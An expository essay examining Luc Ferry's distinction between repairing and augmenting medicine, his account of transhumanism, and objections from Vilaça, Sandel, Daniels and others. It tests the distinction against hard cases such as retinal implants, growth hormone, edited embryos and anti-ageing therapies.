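# Luc Ferry on therapeutic medicine and human augmentation

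## Ferry's two models of medicine: repair and augmentation

The French philosopher Luc Ferry distinguishes two aims of medicine. One is to repair what illness or accident has damaged. The other, which he calls augmentation, is to improve human capacities rather than just restore them, including in healthy people. In his account, doctors pursued only repair for thousands of years, and medicine is now taking up augmentation as well. He draws the distinction to explain transhumanism, the movement that wants to use science and technology to improve human beings physically, intellectually, emotionally and morally.

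Ferry, born in 1951, taught political science and philosophy at universities in Lyon, Caen and Paris. He was France's minister of education from May 2002 to March 2004, under President Jacques Chirac. He is a secular humanist and a critic of deep ecology, which he thinks gives nature a moral standing it does not have.

Ferry set out the distinction at length in the introduction to *La révolution transhumaniste* (2016), published in Spanish as *La revolución transhumanista*. He returned to transhumanism in two articles, *À quoi bon vivre deux cents ans ?* (2019), for the French journal *Pouvoirs*, and *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?* (2023), for a Brazilian journal. His book on artificial intelligence, *IA* (2025), takes up some of the same questions. Ferry often presents transhumanist arguments in detail without adopting them, so a given passage may not express his own opinion.

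### The therapeutic model

Ferry writes that since the earliest times, medicine has rested on the simple idea of "repairing" in living beings what disease has "damaged". In his example, ancient Greece, the physician looked after health, by which Ferry means the harmony of the biological body, much as the judge looked after the harmony of the social body. Each tried to restore order, the physician after disease and the judge after crime. The physician was guided by two reference points, the normal and the pathological. On this model, a doctor knows when to start and when to stop, because the work is over once the patient is back to normal.

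In the plainer 2023 version, Ferry writes that people call a doctor when they are ill or have had an accident, and that the doctor's only role is to care for them. He adds that many physicians still accept only this model.

Ferry gives only a brief history of the therapeutic model. In the first chapter of the 2016 book, he claims that almost everyone tends spontaneously to see nature as fixed and so to assume that medicine can only heal. He traces this tendency to a long Judeo-Christian and humanist tradition. In *Transumanismo*, a critical review of the book, Vilaça (2022) replied that a habit instilled by tradition is not spontaneous, and that a widespread opinion about medicine's task, even a religious one, does not reveal what medicine essentially is. The objection is fair, but it weakens the case for therapy-only medicine more than it weakens Ferry's. He uses the therapeutic model to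 describe how doctors and patients have thought, and does not argue from its age that medicine should only heal.

### Augmentation

Ferry uses *augmentation* to translate the English "enhancement", and he explains it by comparison with augmented reality, the software that lays virtual images over real ones. A visitor can point a phone at a monument and see when it was built, who designed it and what it was for. The phone adds information without correcting any fault in the monument or the visitor's eyes, and augmentation in medicine likewise adds to a body that may already be healthy. The medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin gave memory, vision, lifespan and the capacity to reproduce as examples when it introduced a podcast with Ferry.

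The comparison makes augmentation sound milder than some of what Ferry has in mind. The monument is unchanged once the phone is put away, but Ferry himself says that a change to the germline, the cells that carry genes to the next generation, could alter the species irreversibly.

Ferry says four groups of technologies, which he calls NBIC, make augmentation possible: nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology (big data, the internet of things) and cognitive science, in which he includes artificial intelligence and robotics. He adds 3D printing and the joining of human bodies with machines. He emphasizes that these fields are converging, and expects them to change medicine and the economy more in forty years than the previous four thousand years did, though he offers no calculation to support this forecast. By 2023 he was naming more specific tools, including CRISPR-Cas9, which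 cuts and pastes sequences of DNA, and the reprogramming of adult cells into stem cells, which can then develop into many kinds of tissue.

### What Ferry means by transhumanism

In 2016 Ferry described transhumanists mainly by what they campaign for: intensive use of stem cells, reproductive cloning, human-machine hybrids, genetic engineering and germline changes, all to improve the human condition. The 2023 article gives a more systematic definition, made up of six ideas.

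1. Medicine should add augmentation to treatment.
2. It should lengthen healthy life by slowing ageing, and perhaps reversing parts of it, so that people might live to 130, 140 or 150. (The record is Jeanne Calment's 122 years.)
3. Societies that have fought economic and social inequality should also fight natural inequality, the unearned differences in genes and health with which people are born.
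4. Nature is neither sacred nor a moral model.
5. People should move from heteronomy to autonomy, that is, from what is imposed on them from outside to what they choose.
6. None of this involves immortality, or machines with consciousness and emotions. Ferry assigns those hopes to posthumanism and calls them delusions.

The list mixes description with approval. Ferry is largely reporting a transhumanist position when he explains the fight against natural inequality, but he speaks for himself on autonomy and calls the movement's drive to give individuals more freedom excellent. The sixth idea is more a limit that Ferry sets on the other five than a belief that transhumanists share.

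Ferry's account of transhumanism's origins is also open to dispute. He presents it as American in both 2016 and 2023, but Vilaça argues that it developed in Britain over the twentieth century, particularly among scholars connected with Oxford, and that Google's money shows only how successfully the idea has spread.

### Why he speaks of a revolution

Ferry thinks "revolution" is not too strong a word for human augmentation, because it has become possible and people increasingly accept it. Neither reason settles whether augmentation is good.

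Ferry's first example of what is possible, in his 2016 introduction, is an April 2015 experiment in which Chinese geneticists tried to "repair", or even "perfect", the genome of 83 human embryos. The experiment shows that scientists had begun to edit human embryos, but it does not show that they could give a healthy child a better memory. Ferry concedes that parents cannot yet choose a child's intelligence, height or character and that many obstacles remain, though he writes that in theory nothing is impossible any longer.

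By 2023 Ferry was citing a second piece of evidence, the work of Shinya Yamanaka, whose team turned adult cells back into stem cells in 2007. He takes this as proof that the ageing of cells can be reversed, and concludes that critics who dismiss the fight for longevity as science fiction are entirely wrong. He also calls it only a beginning, which seems more accurate, because making a cell young again is far from keeping a person healthy to 150.

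The evidence for growing acceptance is weaker. In 2016 Ferry asserted that the new medical approaches were gaining ground despite the fear they first arouse. In 2023 he reported that unprepared audiences are still usually frightened when he compares a human being to a genetically modified plant. Against this he sets the success of cosmetics, cosmetic surgery and more or less performance-enhancing products, which he takes to show that few people think themselves perfect. Such sales are some evidence of dissatisfaction, but much poorer evidence that the same customers would let a doctor alter their genes or their children's.

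In 2016, Ferry refuses to infer from the technology whether augmentation is good. He calls the belief that whatever science can do must be done a fantasy of omnipotence, and he thinks talk of a transhumanist "nightmare" is exactly as stupid as talk of transhumanist salvation. In his view, science may have both admirable and terrifying results. The 2023 article more formally separates the factual debate (could people live to 150 in good health?) from the philosophical one (would that be desirable?). But its tone is warmer, and in places Ferry argues as an advocate.

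### From an obsolete model to an incomplete one

Between 2016 and 2023 Ferry also changed how he relates the two models. In the 2016 introduction he reports the transhumanists' view, not his own, that the old paradigm, with its distinction between normal and pathological, is obsolete, and that medicine has moved beyond it and should. But a few lines later, explaining in his own voice what the NBIC technologies mean for the health professions, he writes that the point is no longer to repair human beings but to perfect them. A reader could easily conclude that augmentation is meant to replace treatment.

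In 2023 Ferry says there is no question of giving up the therapeutic model, and he points to the millions of people who still die of cancer each year as evidence of how much work remains for a medicine of care. The heading of his first idea is about *completing* therapeutic medicine with an augmentative medicine. He attributes the belief that medicine can now take on a new dimension to some physicians, and notes that others disagree, but he commits to keeping therapeutic medicine in his own voice.

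Vilaça had asked for a similar correction a year earlier. In a review, Vilaça agreed that transhumanists think medicine can go beyond the therapeutic paradigm, but argued that Ferry was wrong to say they consider that paradigm obsolete, because they want to complement therapy with other techniques, not abandon it. Ferry writes in 2023 that new criticisms of the transhumanist project led him to revise his definition, but he does not say who made them.

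One can read the two texts as consistent. A person can believe that "normal" and "pathological" no longer mark the limits of medicine and still want every sick patient treated. On this reading, transhumanists in 2016 reject the limit, while Ferry in 2023 promises to keep the practice of treating the sick. But the 2023 wording does not quite match the position Vilaça describes, in which transhumanists recognise no real boundary between therapy and enhancement because they count therapy as a form of enhancement. Ferry still has two models, with augmentation added to repair, so he must be able to say which one a given treatment belongs to.

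Ferry also came to define transhumanism more narrowly. In the first chapter of the 2016 book, as Vilaça summarises it, he included the pursuit of immortality, and his introduction counted those who want to create a posthuman species as one of two transhumanist camps. In 2023 he excludes both. In the abstract of the 2019 article, Ferry already separates transhumanism from posthumanism, on the ground that posthumanism depends on strong AI, his term for a conscious machine.

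Ferry does not appear to have changed his view of how repair relates to augmentation again. The 2019 abstract is about longer life and its possible advantages. By 2025 he was mainly asking whether AI will replace or complement human beings. The seven questions in the publisher's summary cover topics such as conscious machines, immortality and regulation, but not the purpose of medicine.

### Four reports on the line between therapy and enhancement

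Ferry credits four official reports with making transhumanism respectable enough that governments had to discuss it. He thinks one of them, *Beyond Therapy*, laid the groundwork for the debate between bioprogressives, who favour using biotechnology to augment human beings, and bioconservatives, who oppose it. The Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois, whom Ferry cites, examined the same reports in more detail. In *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, Hottois (2013) sympathises with a moderate transhumanism, and this colours his account of its opponents.

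The National Science Foundation sponsored the American report on converging technologies, which Hottois dates to 2002 and Ferry says was written that year and published the next. Mihail Roco, an engineer, and William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion, edited the report, and its full title includes the goal of "improving human performance". The contributors discuss direct links between brains and machines for use in industry, research and combat, implantable sense organs, exoskeletons, and ways of strengthening memory and even emotion. In Hottois's reading, they start from the idea that at the scale of atoms and molecules there is no absolute difference between inert and living matter or between natural and artificial things. On this view, the human body is a more or less successful result of nature's tinkering that engineers may as well try to improve, and the line between therapy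 and enhancement matters little. The case for acting is as much national as medical. Ferry emphasises the warning that less scrupulous countries might otherwise take the lead, and Hottois notes that one of the report's six main divisions is on national security.

President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics published *Beyond Therapy* in 2003. Leon Kass chaired the Council, and its members included the philosophers Francis Fukuyama and Michael Sandel. The report examines in turn the wish for better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. Ferry and Hottois both read it as defending the line between therapy and enhancement, on the view that biomedicine should restore a natural or normal state and go no further. But in the opening chapter the Council calls this distinction a useful starting point that cannot settle the moral argument. Ferry also infers from the Council's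 alarm that its members must have thought enhancement feasible. That does follow, but what they believed in 2003 is not evidence of what biotechnology can do.

The European Commission's expert group answered the Americans in 2004, with the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur. Its members wanted physical technologies to be used in the body and brain only for therapy, under medicine's traditional ethics. In the slogan Hottois quotes, they accepted engineering "for the mind and for the body" but rejected engineering "of" either. They wanted technology to improve homes, cities and knowledge without altering the people who use them. Ferry puts this report in the bioconservative camp. He stresses its egalitarian argument that genetic improvement would produce inequalities nobody could bear or undo, and its preference for social and political progress over biological progress.

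The European Parliament commissioned the last of the four, *Human Enhancement* (2009), from a German and a Dutch research centre. The researchers defined enhancement as "a modification aimed at improving individual human performance" through scientific or technological intervention in the body. As Hottois points out, this definition does not completely separate enhancement from medical treatment, since treatment also improves a patient's condition. Ferry goes further and says that the researchers wanted the difference between healing and perfecting to disappear. The definition alone does not show that, because a term can cover some treatments and some improvements of healthy people without anyone denying that they differ. The report's approach is nevertheless the one Ferry himself endorses. He thinks the researchers were right to weigh the considerable dangers of augmentation against its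 undeniable advantages, and to ask which limits an international regulator should set instead of forbidding or allowing everything.

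## Cases that fall between treatment and augmentation

In the introduction to *La revolución transhumanista*, Ferry says that the line between healing and improving is often blurred, so that a drug or an operation may belong on either side of it. He also attributes to transhumanist activists the claim that the line has no moral value. Neither claim follows from the other. Nobody can name the day on which a child becomes an adult, but it still matters morally whether someone is a child. The line between people born on odd and even days of the month is sharp, yet it has no moral weight.

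A treatment might count as augmentation because of its aim, its means or its result. Ferry does not distinguish between these, and several of his hard cases look easier to classify when each is considered separately.

### Cosmetic surgery, Viagra and vaccines

Ferry reports a transhumanist argument that augmentation has been going on for years without anyone noticing. Over the last century, surgeons developed cosmetic surgery to beautify people rather than cure them, since ugliness is not a disease (though Ferry adds that it can sometimes have pathological effects). The same operation can rebuild a nose broken in a car crash or reshape a healthy one, but it is usually easy to tell which the surgeon is doing, so cosmetic surgery is a poor example of a blurred line between treatment and augmentation. It does show that doctors were augmenting healthy people long before the NBIC technologies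 arrived, which fits poorly with Ferry's history of a medicine devoted to repair.

Ferry next lists Viagra, alongside other "fortifying" drugs meant to perfect the organism. This is only half right, since some men take it as a treatment. Regulators approved it in 1998 for erectile dysfunction, and a man who takes it after prostate surgery is recovering something he has lost, unlike a healthy man of 25. It makes more sense to classify the uses of a drug than the drug itself, and most uses of Viagra are then easy to classify. A harder case is a man of 70 whose erections are normal for his age. The pill is a treatment if we compare him with himself at 30, but an augmentation if we compare him with other men of 70.

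Ferry says only that it is not always easy to decide where vaccines belong, and he has a better case here. Vaccines prevent disease, which sounds medical, but they do so by giving healthy people an immunity that people do not ordinarily have, which sounds like augmentation. Part of the difficulty comes from Ferry's definition of therapeutic medicine as repairing damage, which excludes all prevention, including advice to stop smoking. A broader definition, on which medicine protects health as well as restoring it, would include vaccines, but it would also include the many improvements that make people harder to injure or infect.

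### The retinal implant

Ferry's most detailed case is retinitis pigmentosa, a degenerative genetic disease that slowly blinds people and, by his figure, affects about 40,000 in France. He writes that a German company had developed a microchip for surgeons to implant behind the retina. The chip turns light into electrical signals, amplifies them and sends them through an electrode to the retina, from which they travel along the optic nerve to the brain as usual. Ferry considers this a good example of an imperceptible passage from therapy to augmentation, because doctors set out to cure a disease and ended up with a hybrid of human and machine. He calls such treatment "therapeutic augmentation", as opposed to classic therapy.

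Ferry has no doubt that implanting a device to treat blindness is desirable. He cites an Englishwoman, blind since childhood, who had never seen her two daughters' faces and who compared herself after the operation to a child at Christmas. There is also little doubt that the aim is therapeutic. Only the means are new, and not entirely so. If adding a machine to a body is enough for augmentation, surgeons have been augmenting patients since they first implanted pacemakers in the late 1950s.

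Brochier, who teaches philosophy at IPC in Paris, objects to the word "augmented" because a prosthesis does not become an organ, and a person with a partly restored function still has a diminished body. He also allows a looser sense, in which people augment themselves whenever they add something that nature did not provide, such as clothes or a house. Nearly all medicine is augmentation in that sense, which makes the word too broad to distinguish anything. The German chip does not qualify as augmentation in Ferry's narrower sense, which requires an improvement that goes beyond repair.

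The clinical record supports Brochier. Ferry wrote that the chip could give patients back much of their sight. His description fits Retina Implant AG's Alpha implants, which the company stopped making in March 2019. *The challenge to meet the expectations of patients, ophthalmologists and public health* (Zrenner, Rubow and Stett, 2019) explained why. Thirty patients had received the latest model. In the clinical trials, some patients could read letters and words or identify facial expressions, but only 40 to 50 per cent benefited in typical daily tasks, and doctors could not predict which ones. The disease the implants treated was also too rare to support a business. According to *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology*, the best visual acuity with the Alpha devices was 20/546, meaning that a patient had to be 20 feet away to see what a healthy eye can see from 546. This is worse than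 20/200, the American threshold for legal blindness.

A newer implant, PRIMA, has done better, though it treats a different disease, geographic atrophy, a late stage of age-related macular degeneration that destroys central vision. A camera on the patient's glasses captures the scene, and the glasses project it in near-infrared light onto a chip two millimetres wide under the retina. *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 38 people with an average age of 79 received the implant. Of the 32 available for testing after a year, 26 had gained at least ten letters on an eye chart, and 27 could read letters, numbers and words with the implant at home. The trial had no control group. Nineteen participants had serious adverse events, most of them early and temporary, and scores on a questionnaire about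 how impaired vision affects daily life did not change.

In October 2026 Science Corp. (2026), which makes PRIMA, reported an average gain of 29 letters after three years. That figure covers only 18 of the original 38 patients, so it may overstate the benefit if people who did badly were more likely to drop out. Stan (2026) reported in *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* that PRIMA won European approval in July 2026, which allows sales in 30 countries, and that the company is seeking approval in the United States.

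PRIMA's glasses can magnify up to twelve times, which no natural eye can do. With this and other image processing, some participants read print ten times finer than the chip's pixels alone would allow. They still see far less than a healthy person does. But suppose a later model gave its users normal sight, and the next gave them sharper sight than that. At some point treatment would have become augmentation, even though the operation was the same. That would be a true grey area because of how much people could see, not because they had a machine in the eye.

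### Two short men

Ferry illustrates the claim that the line between treatment and augmentation has no moral weight with an example he says transhumanists like. Two men are no taller than about 1.45 metres. One had an illness in childhood, and the other has short but otherwise normal parents.

1. Both men suffer from their height, and suffer equally, in a society that rightly or wrongly values tall people more.
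2. What gives doctors a reason to help is the suffering, whatever caused it.
3. So doctors have as much reason to help the man who inherited his height as the man who was ill.
4. So the difference between "pathological" and "normal" shortness has no ethical importance.

The argument depends on the second step, to which there is a well-developed reply. In the 1970s, the American philosopher Christopher Boorse defined disease as an internal state that reduces some function of the body below what is statistically typical for people of the same age and sex. On this definition, illness impaired one man's growth, while the other man's body grew as it should have. Norman Daniels, a philosopher of health care, added that this matters because normal functioning protects people's fair share of opportunities. He argued that this is why a society owes its members medical care in particular, though not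 a medical remedy for every disadvantage.

Daniels discussed a case much like Ferry's, which the paediatricians David Allen and Norman Fost described in 1990. Two boys would both grow to about 160 centimetres, one because a brain tumour had left him with too little growth hormone and the other because his parents were short. Daniels admitted that treating only one of them looks arbitrary. He still defended the distinction between treatment and augmentation as a workable guide to what health insurance should cover, but he did not think it settled which treatments doctors may offer.

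Daniels's own principle seems to cover both boys. If being short deprives them of the same opportunities, it is hard to see why only the one with a malfunction should have a claim to treatment. This is a strong objection to using impaired function as the sole test of who gets help, but it does not establish the transhumanists' conclusion. It shows that the boys have equal claims as far as height is concerned, and a society could respect that by treating neither and trying to value height less. The boy who was ill may also need treatment for other effects of his illness, in which case the cause does matter.

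American regulators had to decide this question in 2003, when the Food and Drug Administration approved growth hormone for very short children with no hormone deficiency or other known cause. The treatment only works while a child is still growing, so the patients are children rather than grown men. To qualify, a child had to be more than 2.25 standard deviations below the average height for their age and sex, roughly the shortest 1.2 per cent, so Ferry's second man would probably have qualified as a boy.

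The agency therefore accepted that a child need not have an identifiable disease to be treated, but it judged eligibility by height rather than by suffering, the transhumanists' test. The manufacturer might have struggled to meet that test, because researchers have found little evidence that the few centimetres gained after years of injections make children happier.

### An edited embryo

Ferry supports gene repair. In 2016 he wrote that if surgeons could one day correct a defective gene in an embryo, there would be no reasonable grounds for opposing it. In 2023 he said of a serious disease caused by a single mutated gene that if doctors can replace the gene with a healthy one, they should. Both statements are about repair, so they do not cover the births that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018, of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV.

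The embryos had no genetic defect to correct. He tried to disable a working gene, CCR5, which codes for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but washing the sperm, which He's team also did, already prevents infection at conception. The editing could only protect the girls later in life. (A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year.)

This resembles a vaccine in its aim, which is to protect a healthy person against an infection they may never meet. The result also occurs naturally in about one per cent of people of northern European descent, who are born without a working copy of CCR5. But a vaccine trains the immune system to do what it already does, whereas He was trying to remove a working part of it. People without that part seem more likely to fall seriously ill with West Nile virus. The change would also pass to the girls' children.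 The protection was poor as well, since one twin appears to have kept a working copy of the gene.

Someone could therefore consistently approve of vaccines and reject this experiment without deciding whether either is augmentation. The objections to the experiment are that the risk was unnecessary and that the girls' descendants would inherit the change. These objections would be just as serious if everyone agreed to call the procedure therapy.

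### Ageing

Drugs against ageing are the hardest of Ferry's cases, because people disagree about what the drugs would be treating. When Ferry told his friend the philosopher André Comte-Sponville about the book, Comte-Sponville replied, with some irony, that we can't consider old age and death to be diseases. Ferry says he is entirely right, and adds that in Darwinian terms ageing and death are useful to the species, since individuals have little left to do once they have passed on their genes.

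Ferry then cites Comte-Sponville's own philosophical dictionary, which defines old age as the wear of a living being, a process that reduces its power to exist, think and act. He argues that nearly everyone would prefer to stay young, and asks why we shouldn't therefore regard ageing as an evil to get rid of if we can. This may be a good question, but it doesn't answer Comte-Sponville, who denied that ageing is a disease, not that it is bad. Loneliness is bad too, but that doesn't make it a medical problem.

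Boorse's definition does not help much with ageing, because it compares people with others of the same age. An 80-year-old with the typical arteries of an 80-year-old counts as healthy, so a drug that gave her the arteries of a 40-year-old would be augmentation. But compared with her own earlier self, she would be getting back what she had lost. Reversing ageing fits Ferry's picture of repairing damage better than vaccination does, but it is unclear which condition doctors should restore.

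A distinction that Ferry draws in 2023 offers one way to decide. He separates life expectancy at birth, which has risen sharply over three centuries, from longevity, meaning how long human beings can live at all. There were already centenarians in antiquity, only fewer of them. A doctor who prevents a death at 5 or at 50 lets a patient reach an age that other people already reach. A doctor who kept patients alive to 150 would be giving them something no human being has ever had, and it seems reasonable to call that augmentation even if every step along the way consisted of repairs. (Whether it would be worth having is a separate question.)

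To argue that a much longer life is possible, Ferry relies on Yamanaka's reprogramming of adult cells, which won a Nobel Prize in 2012. He also reports a warning from the geneticist Axel Kahn that an organism is a whole, so changing one part of it is likely to upset others, perhaps disastrously. Ferry accepts that the warning is sound and deserves attention, but he replies that equally serious scientists disagree, and that ruling out a much longer life in advance would itself be ideological. In 2016 he admitted that there had been no real advances yet, though research on fungi and fruit flies was progressing.

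Kahn's warning applies rather well to Yamanaka's method. A skin cell that fully reverts to a stem cell is no longer a skin cell, and when researchers switched on Yamanaka's four genes in living mice, some developed tumours. Several groups now work on partial reprogramming, in which they stop the process after the cell becomes younger but before it loses its identity.

In January 2026 American regulators cleared the Boston company Life Biosciences to begin the first human trial of this approach. The company's therapy uses three of the four genes and goes into the eyes of people with glaucoma or another disease of the optic nerve. The trial mainly tests whether the therapy is safe. No trial has yet followed people for long enough to show that any rejuvenation treatment lengthens human life. Because the patients in the Life Biosciences trial have a recognised disease, this first attempt to rejuvenate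 cells inside the human body is ordinary medicine in its aim. If it works, people with healthy but ageing eyes will presumably ask for it too.

### Can a blurred line be a real one?

In *Enhancement* (2015), the French philosopher Jérôme Goffette asks whether medicine can be distinguished from enhancement and whether we should act on the distinction. He thinks we should. He calls the modification of people for non-medical purposes "anthropotechnics" and wants to treat it as a separate practice. Ferry, by contrast, wanted augmentation to complete medicine by 2023, presumably with the same doctors doing both. One reason to separate them is that a doctor has a duty to help the sick, while it is far from obvious that anyone has a duty to make a healthy client taller. The weakness of Goffette's proposal is that many products would be used in both practices, as Viagra already is.

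Michael Hauskeller, a German philosopher who works in Britain, is more worried about how people come to see an ordinary human life. He criticises supporters of enhancement for presenting it as therapy, as though being human were an illness. If forgetting, growing old and dying are symptoms, then everyone is sick, and there is no state of health at which a doctor could stop. Creating a second profession would not solve this problem, because clients of anthropotechnics could still believe that something was wrong with them.

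Both positions depend on a difference between sickness and health, but the difference doesn't have to be sharp. The American rule on growth hormone is an example. Its cutoff of 2.25 standard deviations below the mean height is arbitrary, and a child just above it is hardly any different from a child just below, but it doesn't follow that a child of average height has the same claim to treatment.

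## Ferry's case for allowing augmentation, and the objections

Even if treatment and augmentation are different, Ferry doesn't think doctors must stop at treatment. His 2023 article contains three arguments for going further, which concern justice, the moral standing of nature, and autonomy. He mostly attributes the argument about justice to transhumanists, though with obvious sympathy, and makes the other two himself. He is writing against critics on the anticapitalist left and the religious right who, he complains, bring up Hitler as soon as anyone mentions augmentation.

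### Justice and the natural lottery

The argument from justice, as Ferry presents it, goes like this:

1. Welfare states have fought economic and social inequality, and have done some good.
2. The distribution of genes is also blind and undeserved. Parents whose child has a disability or a genetic disease did nothing to bring it about.
3. Human beings may become able to correct that distribution.
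4. So societies should fight natural inequality too, and move "from chance to choice".

The slogan is the title of a 2000 book on genetics and justice by Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler. In *La revolución transhumanista* Ferry calls the book a founding text of the movement. The description is slightly odd, since Daniels defended the distinction between treatment and augmentation as a guide for health insurance.

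Ferry calls the genetic lottery blind, amoral and unjust, but something amoral can hardly be unjust. The American philosopher John Rawls, who did the most to bring the idea of a natural lottery into political philosophy, held that the distribution of talents is neither just nor unjust, and that only the way institutions deal with it can be just or unjust. Ferry's argument still holds if Rawls is right, because once doctors can cure a genetic disease, a society that leaves some children untreated has made a decision that may be unfair.

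The argument mostly supports repair. Ferry's examples are a malformation, a disability and a genetic disease. Giving children with these conditions the health that others enjoy reduces inequality, whereas an exceptional memory for a healthy child would increase it. The argument also supports some augmentation, because the lottery distributes talents as well as diseases. A woman with a poor but normal memory has also been unlucky, and one could argue on the same grounds for raising everyone to the level of the luckiest. But the argument gives no reason to go beyond what the lottery has ever produced, for example by extending life to 150 years, and Ferry says that longer life is the heart of the transhumanist project. If everyone lived thirty years longer, the gap between the long-lived and the short-lived would stay the same.

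In a 2016 interview with the magazine *L'Express*, Ferry compared the retinal chip for blind patients with an imaginary chip that would give its owner the eyesight of an eagle (discussed in Oliveira, 2023, *Transumanismo, pós-humanismo e regulação, sob a ótica de Luc Ferry e intérpretes*). He saw a danger that the imaginary chip would create a biological inequality and encourage people to compete over it. In the introduction to his book, he also predicts that inequalities in access to the new medicine will grow and become harder to bear.

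The 2023 article is more optimistic about the welfare state. Ferry writes that rich and poor children have the same teachers and that he knows no doctor who treats patients differently according to their wealth. This is generous even to French schools and hospitals. Augmentation would reduce natural inequality only if everyone could get it on roughly the same terms as schooling. If clinics sold it to whoever could pay, rich families would add a biological advantage to their economic one.

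The American political philosopher Michael Sandel has a deeper worry, that the welfare state depends on the lottery Ferry wants to correct. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he describes human powers as a gift, meaning that they are never wholly our own doing. In *Entre la sacralisation de la vie et l'essentialisation de la nature humaine* (2017), the sociologist Le Dévédec quotes a passage in which Sandel objects to the wish to master everything, because it hides the fact that our abilities are a gift and may destroy our appreciation of that gift.

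Assis (2025), in *A incompatibilidade entre eugenia positiva e capitalism*, sets out the three virtues that Sandel thinks are at stake. The first is the humility parents learn from raising children they did not design. The second is a limited sense of responsibility. Sandel argues that if parents could choose their children's genes, others would hold them answerable for every trait they had selected or failed to select. The third is the willingness to share risks, as in health insurance, which depends partly on nobody knowing who will be unlucky. If health became a choice, the healthy might see no reason to pay for the sick.

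Sandel's point about solidarity is the most awkward for Ferry, because it implies that his remedy for inequality would undermine the welfare state he takes as his model. But Sandel has little evidence for this prediction. France's public health insurance is compulsory, so healthy people can't leave it, and gene editing wouldn't prevent accidents such as car crashes. Sandel's fear about responsibility is more plausible, since people already ask some parents of children with Down's syndrome why they didn't have a test.

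Ferry takes Sandel seriously. According to Vilaça, the second chapter of Ferry's 2016 book concentrates on the last chapter of Sandel's, and Ferry calls what Sandel fears an unbridled will to mastery. Ferry has a similar fear, but about giant companies rather than parents. In his introduction, he worries that technology now embodies a will to power without brakes or limits, which may leave democracies behind.

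Ferry's claim in the 2023 article that nature is totally indifferent to us could serve as a reply to Sandel, since it implies that a child's genetic disease is not a gift from anyone. But Sandel can agree that the disease should be cured. He thinks treating a sick child allows her natural capacities to flourish instead of overriding them, and he objects only when parents try to improve on those capacities. Ferry's best example is therefore not an objection to Sandel's position.

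### The old eugenics and the new

Critics often call the plan to correct the natural lottery eugenics. Ferry grants that the word fits "in a sense", and then argues that this eugenics is the exact inverse of the exterminating kind. The 2016 book lists four differences:

- Individuals choose, where the state used to decide.
- The aim is to make people more equal, where the old eugenics discriminated between them.
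- The new eugenics is democratic in spirit.
- It repairs the weak, where the old eugenics eliminated them.

The first difference is real and important. In the twentieth century, governments in the United States, Sweden and Germany sterilised people against their will, and no parent who asks a clinic for help is doing anything comparable. Whether augmentation would make people more equal depends on who could get it.

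Ferry's last difference holds for gene repair but not for everything he counts as liberal eugenics. In the introduction to *La revolución transhumanista*, he writes that 97 per cent of pregnant women who know they may have a child with Down's syndrome choose abortion, and concludes that a certain liberal eugenics is no longer taboo, if it ever was. One can defend the right to make that choice, but abortion doesn't repair genes, and neither does testing several embryos and implanting the healthiest.

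The comparison also leaves out the part of the old eugenics movement that most resembles augmentation. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted gifted people to have more children. Philosophers still call the attempt to improve people "positive" eugenics and the attempt to prevent disease "negative" eugenics. Ferry shows convincingly that curing a child is the opposite of killing one, but what some transhumanists want is closer to Galton's hope of raising a more gifted generation. They differ from him mainly in leaving parents free to choose.

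### A better heart

Ferry's second argument responds to people who think the natural order should guide how we live. He counts some ecologists, positive psychologists and religious believers among them.

1. Nature, left uncorrected, gets rid of the weak, the sick, the old and the disabled. The antelope with a broken leg is the first to be eaten.
2. Pensions, free health care and the protection of disabled people all go against this, and they are among the finest things human beings have invented.
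3. So nature is no moral model, and the human genome is neither sacred nor untouchable.
4. So the fact that a change would be unnatural is no reason to refuse it.

The second step is open to objection. Charles Darwin thought that natural selection had also produced sympathy, so helping the weak may be as natural as preying on them. But Ferry's conclusion still holds, because if nature contains both, we can't use it to decide which to imitate.

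Ferry applies the conclusion first to a child with a serious single-gene disease, whom he says doctors must treat if they can. He then goes further and asks why, if medicine could give him a better heart than the one his parents gave him, with the prospect of a more pleasant life and a longer youth, he should refuse it because of a natural law of divine origin.

Ferry says doctors have a duty to treat the child, but about the heart he only asks why anyone should abstain. The difference is justified, because the duty comes from the child's disease, not from the fact that genes aren't sacred. A man with a sound heart has no disease, so the child's case doesn't oblige a surgeon to operate on him. But an appeal to a sacred natural order would still be a bad reason to turn him away.

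There are other reasons to turn him away. Surgeons would have to open a healthy man's chest, and the new hearts might be scarce, with patients whose hearts are failing waiting for them. If his own heart were failing, it would be perverse to insist on a replacement no better than the original. Ferry is most persuasive in this version of the case, which is an example of what he calls therapeutic augmentation. In one respect the heart raises fewer problems than the gene, since an adult can decide whether to accept the operation and a future child can't make that choice about a gene.

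### Cicero and Rousseau on old age

People need a reason to want a longer youth, not just permission to interfere with nature. Ferry finds that reason by contrasting the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau with the Roman statesman and writer Cicero.

Cicero's dialogue on old age treats the stages of life as natural necessities that a wise person accepts. In the passages Ferry quotes, Cicero calls nature the best of guides and argues that, since it has arranged the other periods of life admirably, it is unlikely to have botched the last act like a playwright without talent. He says that life has to end, as fruit ripens and falls, and that resisting this would be like the Giants making war on the gods. He also argues that old age would weigh no less on someone who lived eight hundred years than on someone who lived eighty, and that even a short life is long enough to live wisely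 and honourably.

In the *Discourse on the Origin of Inequality* (1755), Rousseau argues that human beings alone can become imbeciles because an animal acquires nothing and so has nothing to lose. Human beings have what he calls perfectibility, the capacity to go on developing, but old age or accidents can make them lose everything they have gained through it, so that they fall lower than the animals. Ferry thinks this is undeniable. If freedom and a history of one's own distinguish human beings from animals, then education has no natural stopping point, but old age blocks it by taking away strength, mobility and eventually quickness of mind.

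Ferry always insists on longer youth, not longer old age. Cicero's question about eight hundred years is a good objection to seven centuries of old age, but it has much less force against someone who wants to keep learning with an undamaged mind. Ferry adds that many people feel they will die just as they are beginning to be a little less stupid.

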